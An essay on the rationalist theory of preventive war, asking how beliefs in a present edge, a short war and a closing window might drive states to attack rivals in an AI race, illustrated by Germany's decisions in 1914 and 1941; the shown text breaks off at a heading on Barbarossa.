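# Preventive war, belief in a decisive advantage, and the AI race

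## Preventive war and the beliefs that make it look rational

A preventive war is one that a state starts because fighting now looks better than facing a stronger rival later, even though it doesn't expect that rival to attack soon. Historians have found this reasoning in decisions for war going back nearly three thousand years. More recently, researchers have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) could give governments a new reason to start such wars. A state might attack a rival that it expects to pull far ahead through AI, or use force to keep a lead it already has.

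The theory of preventive war comes mostly from political science, and it is fairly precise about what a government has to believe before such a war makes sense. A rational government can hold these beliefs, and they can be true. But they often concern things nobody can check at the time, such as how strong a rival will be in ten years, so a government can reason well and still start a war it would have rejected with better estimates.

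### Prevention and preemption

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), sums up the preventive logic as "better now than later". Leaders who expect to decline relative to a rising rival fear that they will have less leverage in negotiations, face growing demands and perhaps have to fight a war on worse terms. Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is an example. Russia was finishing the Trans-Siberian railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying its naval base at Port Arthur, and Japan's leaders feared the power this would give Russia in East Asia.

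A state launches a preemptive attack to strike first when it believes the other side is about to attack. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields as an example. Such a state would rather avoid war altogether but sees no choice, whereas a state that fights preventively wants a war soon to avoid a worse one later.

The broader term "preventive attack" covers any use of force, cyberattack or sabotage meant to stop a rival gaining strength, whether or not a war results. Israel's destruction of a Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 was a preventive attack that did not lead to war. Levy excludes covert action from his definition of preventive war, but the broader term is useful because a government worried about a rival's AI project may use sabotage long before it considers an invasion.

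Writers often mix up these terms. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, warns of "pre-emptive war" in the period before one state builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. On the definitions above, that war would be preventive. One argument for dropping the distinction is that it owes less to analysis than to "a strong moral preference", according to the Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Pentagon. Some cases are also borderline, such as a hostile coalition that has formed but not yet acted. But the distinction matters because the remedies differ. A state that fears an attack next week needs evidence that the other side is standing down, while one that fears its position in ten years needs a promise about conduct that far ahead, which is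 much harder to supply.

Levy is cautious about calling a war preventive, because most wars have several causes and he can think of none in which the preventive motive alone was enough. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, by contrast, counted every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 as preventive. It is therefore safer to ask how much the motive contributed to a given war.

### Why both sides should prefer a bargain

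War destroys things, and both sides know this beforehand. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) builds its account of war on that fact. Suppose two people have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, in which case each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The range of acceptable bargains, from $30 to $70, is as wide as the combined $40 cost of fighting.

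The result assumes only that there is some true probability that each side would win, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. It also refutes a common explanation of war, that it happens when both sides expect to gain more than they lose. Even then, some bargain would have given both sides the same expected outcome without the losses of fighting. An explanation of war must therefore account for why they fail to reach such a bargain.

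Fearon finds two convincing answers, and one is private information. If each of the two people feels certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. Rational opponents could in principle share what they know and correct their estimates, but each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength, or sometimes to hide it. Before 1904 most Russians thought poorly of the Japanese army. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it claimed its forces were good, and Japan might have spoiled its plan by explaining how it meant to win.

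The other answer, which covers preventive war, is a commitment problem. A rising state may want to avoid war while it is weak, and may offer generous terms to do so, but it cannot bind itself to keep offering them once it is strong, because no authority above the two states would enforce the promise. The declining state foresees this. Both governments may agree completely about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later, and Fearon points out that war then comes partly *because* they agree. In his model, too, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack. His illustration is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody in Washington expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated Gulf oil would have had a great deal of bargaining power over it.

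Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives another reason to take this second mechanism seriously. In 1939 Britain became more willing to fight because it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. If ignorance were the only cause of war, that knowledge should have made war less likely.

### Fearon's condition for a preventive war

Fearon turned the argument into a model with an exact threshold. Two states, one of them rising, divide something worth 1 in every period, forever. The rising state wins a war with probability p₁ if it is fought now, and with a higher probability p₂ if it is fought in any later period. The winner takes everything from then on. War reduces the declining state's payoff by c per period. The declining state values the next period at δ times the present one, where δ is between 0 and 1, so the whole stream of periods is worth 1/(1 − δ) today.

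If the declining state fights at once, it can expect

(1 − p₁ − c) / (1 − δ).

Suppose it waits instead. From the second period on, the rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking a war. That leaves the declining state with just what a war would then bring it, 1 − p₂ − c in each period (provided the cost is low enough for this to be above zero). The rising state can be generous in the first period, while it is still weak, but the most it can hand over is the whole of that period's prize, which is 1. So the best peace on offer is worth

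1 + δ(1 − p₂ − c) / (1 − δ).

War is the better choice when the first expression is larger than the second. Multiply both by (1 − δ), cancel what appears on both sides, and the condition is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ).

The right-hand side in Fearon's article has (1 − δ)² because he counts the cost of war as a lump sum. Spreading that sum over the periods gives the form above.

Suppose a declining state gives each period nine-tenths of the weight of the one before (δ = 0.9) and thinks its rival would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today (p₁ = 0.30). All the periods together are then worth 10, and a war cost of 0.2 per period equals a lump sum of 2.

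| Rival's expected later chance, p₂ | Cost of war, c | δp₂ − p₁ | c(1 − δ) | Value of war now | Value of best peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 5.00 | 2.80 | attack |
| 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 5.00 | 5.05 | wait |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 6.00 | 5.95 | attack |

When the expected shift in power is large, war is much the better choice and small errors don't matter, but when the shift is small, they can change the decision. In the second row, the declining state waits, but it would attack if it raised its forecast of p₂ by one percentage point, and no intelligence service can estimate such things that precisely. In the third row, it attacks because it has halved its estimate of the war's cost.

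Halving the cost of war only lowers the value of p₂ at which the state attacks from about 0.356 to 0.344. The effect is small because a state that finds war costly today will also find it costly tomorrow, and the stronger rival will exploit this in bargaining, so most of the cost drops out of the comparison. But that holds only if war costs the same whenever it comes. Leaders may well think that a quick, low-cost victory is available this year and won't be later. If war costs c₁ now and c₂ later, the right-hand side becomes c₁ − δc₂. With c₁ = 0.1 and c₂ = 0.2, it falls to −0.08, and the expected rise in cost is enough to make the state attack even if it expects its chances of winning to stay the same.

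The result also depends on assuming that the power shift happens in one step and is permanent, that the rising state makes all the demands, that each country acts as a single rational actor, and that both know all the numbers, including p₂. Real governments have to guess these numbers, and Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro later built a model that includes this uncertainty. Fearon also assumes that the rising state cannot give away its new strength. A state that can do so has good reason to, since limiting its own growth may save it from attack. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation," in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some as well.

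In Powell's version of the model, the declining state makes the offers instead, so it keeps the gains from avoiding war, and only a larger shift in power leads it to fight. If both states are patient, war follows when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that a war destroys. A war that destroys a fifth of the prize is worth fighting only to prevent a shift of more than 25 percentage points. If leaders persuade themselves that it will destroy only a tenth, a shift of just over 11 points is enough. Optimism about how much a war will destroy therefore matters far more in Powell's version than in Fearon's, and which version fits a given case depends on which state has more bargaining power.

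Powell argues more broadly that the same mechanism lies behind conflicts that look quite different. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side could secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides would save by staying at peace. This change has to be large and fast, but it can come from territory as well as from factories or armies. When Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland in 1939, the Finns refused largely because they believed he would use the gain to press for more. In Fearon's reading, both sides wanted to avoid the war that followed.

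### An edge, a short war and a closing window

The symbols correspond to three beliefs, and leaders weighing a preventive war have to hold some mixture of them. The belief in a present edge, that we would probably win if we fought now, is a low estimate of p₁. The belief in a short war, that fighting will be over in days, weeks or a few months at bearable cost, is a low estimate of c. The belief in a closing window, that we can win today but soon won't be able to, is a high estimate of p₂ compared with p₁.

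Levy had proposed a similar list less formally in 1987. He argued that the strength of the preventive motive depends on four expectations: how fast the state's military position is declining, how far behind it will end up, how likely a future war is, and how likely the state is to win now with acceptable losses. The likelihood of a future war has no counterpart in Fearon's formula, which assumes that the declining state gives way later. It matters in practice because leaders who think war is inevitable compare fighting now with fighting later and no longer consider peace an option.

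In his 2011 article, Levy argues that permanent shifts in power alarm governments more than temporary ones. In his view, the critical reason for Britain's policy of appeasement was its expectation in the mid-1930s that Germany's gains would be temporary. Leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will rise tend to judge by how fast it is rising, and a fast rise leaves less time to arm, find allies or reach a settlement. Even a limited shift can provoke an attack if it takes the rival past a threshold, most clearly when the rival acquires nuclear weapons.

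The formula oversimplifies the effect of an advantage. A state is most tempted to fight a preventive war when it could win now but is no longer sure how long that will last. Weak states rarely fight such wars because they would probably lose. A state with an enormous advantage over a small but growing rival faces no near threat, so it can wait.

Personal and domestic considerations can favour either delay or war. A politician who starts a war is held responsible for the harm it does, while a successor faces the consequences of waiting, and this favours delay. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". But psychologists have found that people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so a government that believes it is in decline may be more willing to risk war.

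These beliefs also differ in how well events can test them. A war soon shows whether the attacker had an edge and whether the fighting would be short, but it can never show whether the window was closing, because the attack changes the rival's future. Leaders who start a preventive war and their critics can therefore go on disagreeing about whether it was necessary. Some evidence comes from cases where both sides thought time was against them. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, France feared a rising Prussia while Prussia worried about reforms to the French army. Levy suggests this can happen because at least one side has misread the trend or because the two are measuring different kinds of power.

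### Fear of the first blow

A state that foresees no long-term decline may also attack because striking first gives it an advantage. Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose whichever state attacks first wins with probability 0.7, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.15 of the prize by fighting. Each state can then expect 0.55 of the prize from striking first, so each needs at least that share to hold back. Those shares add up to 1.1, so no division of the prize satisfies both. In Powell's terms, this is also a shift in power, but an immediate one, because a state that keeps negotiating lets its opponent strike first.

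In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling studied how fear of being attacked might feed on itself. One side sees a small chance that the other will attack. It realises that the other side, knowing this, may attack out of nervousness, which makes an attack somewhat more likely, and the other side can reason the same way. Schelling asked whether this "multiplier" could trap two players who both reasoned correctly. Powell later argued that it could not trap rational opponents. Fearon also doubts that it could. He argues that if neither side wants to attack unless the other does, they should be able to avoid war by talking. Even in July 1914, at the height of what scholars call the cult of the offensive, he finds no leaders reasoning that one side would attack whatever they agreed. He thinks it more likely that an advantage in striking first makes other disputes more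 dangerous by narrowing the range of workable bargains.

Nuclear weapons made the problem most acute. A disarming first strike is an attack that destroys or disables a rival's nuclear forces before it can use them. Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, disputed the common assumption that neither superpower would dare to attack once both had the bomb. He argued that deterrence required second-strike capability, meaning forces that could survive an attack and then strike back. Missiles in underground silos and on submarines came to provide this capability, which removes most of the benefit of striking first. It also discourages preventive war, because retaliation on that scale would do more damage than any victory could justify, so a state does better to accept even a steep decline than to fight. Both effects last only as long as leaders believe that enough of the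 rival's forces would survive to retaliate.

### The leader's temptation and the laggard's

Preventive war can appeal to the leading state in an AI race as well as to the one behind. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether states might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. A state might fight to secure AGI's advantages for itself or to deny them to a rival. They consider war unlikely in absolute terms, but think a state is relatively more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

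A leading state can be a declining state in the model's sense if it expects to lose its lead. Suppose a government believes it has gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state dominate all the others. It has no reason to hurry if it expects the lead to last, but if it expects rivals to catch up within a year or two, its power is at a peak and it has little time to use it. A lead is therefore dangerous when it looks both overwhelming and short-lived. Whether first-mover advantages in AI (the benefits of getting there before anyone else) last or fade thus matters for the risk of war as well as for commerce.

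The laggard's position is closer to the textbook case. It has to act before the rival's advance is complete, with the forces it has today, and against a capability that may never work as feared. The leader already has the new technology when it decides, which lowers its estimate of p₁. That could be one reason to expect more danger from the leader, though it may be badly mistaken about what its technology can do in a war.

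In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not those beliefs are true. Even if an AGI-enabled disarming strike is technically infeasible, the fear that a rival is close to achieving one could lead a state to attack.

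Short of war, the laggard could try a limited strike or sabotage, which might set the rival back with much smaller losses. Levy singles out different considerations for such strikes: how likely the rival is to respond with force, whether the attack will really degrade the threatening capability, and how long the rival would need to rebuild. If the rival could rebuild in only a few years, the delay may not be worth the risk that the strike starts a war.

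## Germany's decision for war in 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary, its main ally, to punish Serbia, and Russia mobilised its army in Serbia's defence. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later, and its invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the war. German leaders had warned for years that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, so many historians see a preventive motive in their decisions that July. Their letters, diaries and memoranda leave little doubt that they believed their chances of winning a war were shrinking. It is much less clear whether they also believed the war would be short.

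### The fear of Russia in 1917

Russia adopted a Great Programme of rearmament in 1913–14. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) reports that Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent and its officer corps by 29 per cent over four years. Russia was also building railways in Poland that would carry its troops to the German border faster. The German General Staff, which drew up the war plans, calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be so strong that Germany would have little chance of winning a war (Oliver Stein, *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online).

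Civilian leaders shared the fear. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wondered whether to plant new trees on his estate near Berlin, since he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the Foreign Office, wrote on 18 July 1914 that Russia would soon be able to crush Germany by weight of numbers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but "if the conflict should offer itself, we ought not to ...".

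Germany had helped create this danger. It greatly enlarged its army under laws of 1912 and 1913, and in Van Evera's account this provoked an even larger build-up in Russia and France, which then alarmed German leaders.

### What Moltke asked for

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff from 1906, was the nephew of the elder Helmuth von Moltke, the field marshal who had beaten Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. Demands for preventive war were almost a tradition of the office. The elder Moltke had made them in 1875 and 1887, and Alfred von Schlieffen made another in 1905. Stein notes that the political leadership easily dismissed them each time.

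The younger Moltke made his best-known demand for war on 8 December 1912. The ambassador in London had just reported that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it, and the Kaiser, Wilhelm II, summoned Moltke and three admirals to the palace. According to the diary of one of the admirals, Georg Alexander von Müller, in *The "War Council" (December 1912)*, Moltke said that he thought war inevitable, "the sooner, the better", and that the government should do more to make a war against Russia popular. Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the navy office, wanted to put off a major war for a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, while the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster.

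Historians who believe that Germany planned the war well in advance have relied heavily on this entry. But Müller also wrote that the meeting had "almost no results". He complained that Moltke had not drawn the obvious conclusion, which was to give Russia or France an ultimatum that would start a war and leave them with the blame. The diary is good evidence of what Moltke believed in 1912, but it records no decision to act on that belief, and the war did not begin for another twenty months.

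In May 1914 Moltke told Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, his Austro-Hungarian counterpart, that any further waiting would reduce their chances. On 20 May he spoke to Jagow as they drove back to Berlin from a reception in Potsdam. *Krise ohne Ende?* (Nübel, 2014) quotes Jagow's notes of the conversation. Moltke said that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he did not know how Germany would cope after that. For now, he said, Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies. He saw no choice but a preventive war and suggested that Jagow direct German policy towards bringing one about soon. Jagow wrote the notes later, so the wording may not be exact, but Moltke had made the same argument to Conrad. During the July crisis Moltke remarked that "we shall never hit it again so ...".

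"More or less a match" is a modest estimate for a general who is urging war. Others in the army were more confident. According to Lambi's *Epilogue*, German military leaders thought that the Russian army lacked confidence and that a change in the length of military service had weakened the French army. They also thought German howitzers and rifles were better than those of both opponents.

Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg also saw a political opportunity. If the war grew out of Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia, Germany could be sure of its ally's help, which it could not expect in a war over colonies. He later conceded that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and recalled the military's claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated in 1914, but not two years later.

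### A war plan that was running out of time

Germany lay between France and Russia and expected to fight both. The elder Moltke had come to doubt that Germany could defeat one quickly and then turn on the other. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Holger Herwig's *The Marne, 1914*, that Germany could not hope to free itself from its western enemy by a short and successful offensive. He later planned to defend in the west and make a limited attack on Russia, a plan Van Evera thinks Germany should have kept.

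Schlieffen chose the opposite course and set it out in a memorandum for his successor in December 1905. Most of the army would gather in the west. Its right wing would march through Belgium and the Netherlands, around the forts that protected the French frontier, and destroy the French army south-west of Paris about forty days after mobilisation began. Trains would then take the troops east to fight Russia, though Schlieffen never worked out that second campaign. The plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly. Russia had vast distances to cover and few railways, and in 1905 it was also weakened by revolution and its defeat by Japan.

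The younger Moltke kept the outline of Schlieffen's plan but changed enough of it that some historians now speak of a Moltke plan. He strengthened the defence of Alsace-Lorraine with eight new divisions. He also decided not to invade the Netherlands, so that a blockaded Germany could keep trading through a neutral neighbour. That left his armies a narrower corridor through Belgium, which they could use only if they captured the fortress and railway junction of Liège in the first days, before the Belgians had prepared its defence. This made the plan partly preemptive as well as preventive, and Van Evera calls the war preemptive "in some modest measure". In 1913 Moltke also cancelled the alternative plan to send the main army east. From then on, a war with Russia over the Balkans had to begin with an attack on France.

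From about 1910 German intelligence saw that Russia was becoming able to mobilise faster. Germany's war plan allowed forty days to defeat France, and each day Russia saved reduced that time. Germany's chance of winning was therefore shrinking partly because of its own plan. New Russian railways were a danger under any plan, but they were far more dangerous to an army that meant to spend its first six weeks in France.

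Terence Zuber, a retired American officer, disputed much of this. Starting in 1999, he argued that "there never was a 'Schlieffen Plan'" and that the 1905 memorandum, which used units that did not exist, was a plea for a bigger army. Most historians disagreed. Gerhard Gross answered with new documents in a chapter titled "There Was a Schlieffen Plan". The dispute matters less for explaining the decision of 1914 than for understanding Schlieffen's intentions, since Moltke did send most of his army west.

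### The lessons of 1866 and 1870, and Bloch's warning

Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866. In 1870, about six weeks into its war with France, it captured the French emperor and a whole army at Sedan. These victories created the German Empire and gave its army enormous prestige. They suggested that railways, careful staff work and one great encirclement could settle a war before other powers had time to join in.

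But after Sedan, in 1870, a new republican government in Paris raised fresh armies and fought on until January 1871. *The Ambivalence of Learning* (HIS, 2008) recounts that the elder Moltke concluded war had become a "people's war", in which beating the enemy's army was no longer enough. In 1890 he warned the German parliament that the next war might last seven years, or even thirty. In a 1905 letter that Nübel quotes, his nephew, the younger Moltke, also predicted a long and laborious struggle, with a country that would not give in until its whole strength was broken. He thought it would exhaust Germany even if Germany won.

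The fullest public warning came from Ivan Bloch, a banker and railway financier from Russian Poland, whose six-volume *The Future of War* appeared in 1898. A soldier with the new magazine rifle and smokeless powder could fire quickly, at long range and without revealing his position, and anyone attacking his trench had to cross open ground under that fire. Bloch therefore expected terrible losses at first, then a stalemate in which the spade would matter as much as the rifle. He thought economies would collapse before armies did, and that famine, bankruptcy and revolution would decide the outcome. He concluded that a war between great powers could no longer benefit either side.

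Soldiers knew of Bloch's work and, according to The National Interest's *The Great War*, took it to mean that the next war had to be short, because nobody could win a long one. Wishful thinking can easily turn "we must win quickly" into "we will win quickly" with no new evidence. Combat experience did little to correct this. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan's infantry attacked entrenched positions, suffered huge losses and won, and German officers took this as support for attacking.

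### Did German leaders expect a short war?

German leaders made many confident remarks about the war in 1914. Bethmann Hollweg spoke of a "brief storm". The Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, and the Bavarian envoy in Berlin reported that the General Staff expected to beat France within four weeks. Farrar's *The short-war illusion* (1972) gave this outlook the name historians use. His book *The Short-War Illusion* (1973) treats August to October 1914 as the test of the assumption and November and December as the months when it collapsed.

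*Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914* (Förster, 1995) and *Germany and the short-war illusion* (Herwig, 2002) use the army's own papers to argue that senior staff officers privately feared a long war. Moltke's actions support this view. He spared the Netherlands to preserve trade, a choice that made his invasion harder and made sense only if the war might last long enough for a blockade to hurt. He also pressed for larger stocks of food and ammunition, but the Prussian War Ministry blocked him because it believed modern economies were so fragile that whichever side lost the opening campaign would give up.

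The cheerful remarks are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Kaiser was sending men to the front and the envoy was repeating what he had heard. Moltke's 1905 letter and his choices are stronger evidence, because the letter was private and the choices had military disadvantages. On 29 July 1914, in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke warned the chancellor that the coming war would ruin the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades, which suggests that he did not expect a short war.

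German opinion was divided, though. According to Stein, Schlieffen was convinced that France would fall within weeks, and many of his pupils and the War Ministry believed in a short war, while Moltke and well-known military writers such as Colmar von der Goltz did not. Although Moltke, its chief, feared a long war, the General Staff had no plan for one and prepared for the short war it hoped for. Germany's economic preparations were also poor, and its army and navy had no joint strategy.

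Moltke's position was less contradictory than it seems. He thought a later war was certain, and in Fearon's model most of the cost of fighting now cancels out if a later war would be equally costly. On that view, the horror of the war was no reason to delay it.

### The cult of the offensive

In 1984 two articles in the journal *International Security* blamed the war partly on a mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage. Van Evera describes a "cult of the offensive" that spread through Europe's armies and governments while machine guns, barbed wire and railways were making defence stronger. He illustrates its logic with an argument by the French general Ferdinand Foch. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference rises to 10,000, and Foch concluded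 that better guns favour the attack. But the ratio of bullets is still two to one, and the calculation leaves out that the defenders are behind cover while the attackers are in the open.

Van Evera argues that the belief that attack was easy made windows of opportunity and vulnerability look larger than they were. If attack is easy, a modest change in the size of two armies can decide whether one conquers the other, so a rival's growth over three years is a serious threat. If defence is strong, the same growth matters much less, because even a weaker army can defend itself. If Moltke had understood this, he would have seen better choices than preventive war. German leaders also expected weaker countries to give way to a strong attacker. Jagow thought Britain might stay neutral out of fear for its fleet, and as late as 3 August Moltke hoped to come to terms with Belgium.

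Jack Snyder, in the other article, explained why generals in particular liked to attack. An army that attacks can choose the time and place and follow its own plan. Offensive plans also justify large budgets and help soldiers keep civilians out of military affairs. Nothing corrected this bias where civilian control was weak, as in Germany.

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, rejected most of this account. He argued that German leaders understood modern war and expected a long and bloody one, but provoked it anyway to dominate Europe, not because they feared that their enemies would move first. A detailed 2021 summary of his article, under the same title, sets out the evidence, much of it from Förster. By 1911 or 1912, German planners were almost certain that Britain would fight, and some of the officers who best understood how long the war might last were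 also among the keenest to start it.

Lieber criticized defensive realism, the theory that states mainly want security and fight when circumstances, such as an advantage for the attacker, make them feel unsafe. Snyder defended the theory the following year in an exchange of letters with Lieber, *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber 2008). The new evidence weakens Van Evera's claim that leaders were ignorant of what defenders could do. But it undermines less of the theory than Lieber claims, because Moltke's fear of Russia is as well documented as his fear of a long war. Although German officers disagreed about how long the war would last, Stein finds no disagreement about the need for a powerful offensive. An officer could doubt that the attack would work and still think it was Germany's only chance.

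### Was it a preventive war?

The historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany started the war deliberately, to dominate Europe and to shore up its political system at home. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought a preventive war but finds similar thinking in France and Russia, so he does not think the motive makes Germany chiefly responsible. Dale Copeland replies that the resemblance is superficial. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, whereas France and Russia mobilised because they thought war was only days away.

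Stephen Schuker rejects the label "preventive war". He argues that German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed, and that a vague threat at some unknown date cannot make a war preventive. Some Germans' private admissions support him. In 1910 Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who was then running the Foreign Office, said that if Germany did not start a war, nobody else would. Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate, thinks German fears of a rearmed Russia were not unreasonable, though better policies might have dealt with them.

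Schuker's objection is a stronger argument against Germany's fear of Russia than against calling the war preventive. Whether a war is preventive depends on what the leaders who started it believed, and Moltke, Jagow and Bethmann Hollweg all said that they expected Germany to be weaker later. But Germany had strong evidence that Russia would be more powerful in 1917 and very little evidence about how Russia would use that power. Fischer's and Lieber's argument about ambition can also be right, since a government that wants to dominate a continent has its own reason to act before a rival becomes too strong.

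There is also some reason to doubt that Germany was simply waiting for a chance to go to war. Nübel warns against treating the prewar years only as a prelude to war. As late as 24 July 1914, Rear Admiral Albert Hopman, who was in contact with leading men in Berlin, noted that the Foreign Office thought serious complications unlikely in the near future.

### How the expectations turned out

The invasion went wrong within the forty days. Liège held out longer than the planners had hoped, but the Germans took it in time to continue their advance. Russia invaded East Prussia in the middle of August, sooner than Berlin had expected, and Moltke sent two corps from the western front, which arrived after the Russians had already lost at Tannenberg. In France the German armies reached the river Marne exhausted and too few in number, and on 9 September, the thirty-ninth day of mobilisation, they began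 to retreat. Van Evera judges that the French would have smashed the invasion at the frontier if they had stayed on the defensive instead of attacking in Alsace-Lorraine.

Trench warfare followed, much as Bloch had described. He underestimated how long governments could keep their economies and populations at war, but hunger and revolution did help end the fighting in Russia and then in Germany. Estimates of the dead range from 6 to 13 million.

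The belief that the war would be short was wrong. Moltke never fully shared it, but the plan he carried out could succeed only if the war was short. The belief that Germany had an advantage in 1914 was half right. Germany fought France and Russia together for three years and forced Russia to make peace in 1918, but it could not beat a coalition that included Britain from the first week and later the United States.

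Nobody can say whether Germany's chances in a war against Russia were really getting worse. Russia's defeats suggest that the German General Staff gave too much weight to troop numbers. But the army that lost at Tannenberg did not yet have the railways and extra men due by 1917, and the war brought down the Russian state before it could complete them.

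## Germany and Japan in 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii on 7 December and set out to conquer South-East Asia. Leaders in both countries argued that waiting would make their position worse. But German generals expected an easy victory in about three months, whereas Japan's leaders expected a long war and doubted that they could win it. Germany badly underestimated how many soldiers the Soviet Union could field. Japan had a fairly accurate picture of American strength, and its main error was in judging whether the Americans would keep fighting.

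### A plan for eleven to fourteen weeks

The German generals expected the invasion, Operation Barbarossa, to take eleven to fourteen weeks, including a three-week pause for resupply, according to Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe*. Roos, in a popular account, gives the forecast as ten weeks. The plan was for armoured divisions to break through, surround the Soviet armies and destroy them west of the rivers Dvina and Dnieper. The generals believed that the Soviet state would then collapse and they would have little left to do but occupy territory.

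Germany's plan to invade the Soviet Union, like its war plan of 1914, depended on a quick victory. Germany sent three million men, 600,000 vehicles and 625,000 horses towards objectives 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres away, in a country with poor roads and a different railway gauge. It had barely enough men, equipment and ammunition for the short campaign it planned.

The generals had some grounds for confidence. Stalin had dismissed, imprisoned or killed tens of thousands of senior officers, the Red Army had begun its war against Finland badly, and Germany had just beaten France within weeks. But the generals ignored how fast Soviet officers had learned from their mistakes in Finland, where the Red Army went on to win. Megargee also asks why men who served one totalitarian state assumed that another would collapse after a single defeat. The only explanation he can find is racism, because the generals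 saw the Soviet Union as a mob of inferior Slavs under Jewish leadership.

German intelligence knew very little about the Red Army. Military History Visualized's *Operation Barbarossa* quotes one assessment that the Soviet commander "probably has a general staff" and that details were unknown. When Hitler and the army first discussed an invasion in July 1940, they thought the Soviet Union had 50 to 75 good divisions in Europe. By the following summer, the German army estimated about 200 in all. It thought the Red Army had two million men, but it had over five million. It also overestimated the number of units near the frontier by 30 to 50 per cent. Even a perfect encirclement there would therefore have caught a smaller part of the Red Army than the plan required.

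Friedrich Paulus, the deputy chief of the German army's general staff, tested the invasion of the Soviet Union in a war game that showed how little room for error there was. According to *Paulus Develops Marcks Plan*, a self-published history, he raised the intelligence estimate from 202 Soviet divisions to 226, and that change alone made it very hard to win before winter.

### Halder's count

Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff, wrote in his diary on 3 July that the campaign had "been won inside of fourteen days". Three weeks later he expected German troops to be in Moscow and Leningrad by late August and in the Caucasus oilfields by early November. On 11 August he admitted that "we have underestimated the Russian colossus". The army had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360. Many were poorly armed and led, but whenever the Germans destroyed a dozen,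 the Soviets raised another dozen. Halder edited the diary heavily after the war, but he had little reason to invent an entry that showed how wrong he had been.

According to Megargee, the Soviet Union had 401 divisions by 1 August, having formed 144 since the invasion and lost 46. It must therefore have started with about 303, so the German estimate was a third too low on the first day. The Germans also underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could replace its losses, and this did more damage to the plan. By 1 July the Soviets had called up another 5.3 million men. Their planners had assumed that they would lose their whole deployed force every four to eight months, according to *The Russian Defensive Plan*, from the same self-published history as the account of Paulus's war game.

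Soviet equipment also surprised the Germans. Their troops met two tank models, the T-34 and the heavier KV, whose armour the standard German 37-millimetre anti-tank gun could rarely pierce. In a longer version of the August entry, reproduced by the history site Weapons and Warfare, Halder also admitted underestimating the Soviet economy and transport system. In June 1942 a Finnish sound engineer secretly recorded Hitler talking to Finland's commander, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim. Hitler said that if anyone had told him a country could have 35,000 tanks, he would have called them crazy. He also described a single tank factory with more than 60,000 workers.

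Halder's discovery changed little. His doubts soon passed, and the army's earlier optimism returned in September when it captured more than 600,000 men around Kiev. On 1 September Hitler approved an assessment that the war might continue into 1942. Its drafters falsely added that the high command had "always calculated" on this. Having misstated their original forecast, they had no need to ask what else they had got wrong. In October the army attacked towards Moscow and got stuck in the mud that comes every autumn.

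### How far was Barbarossa preventive?

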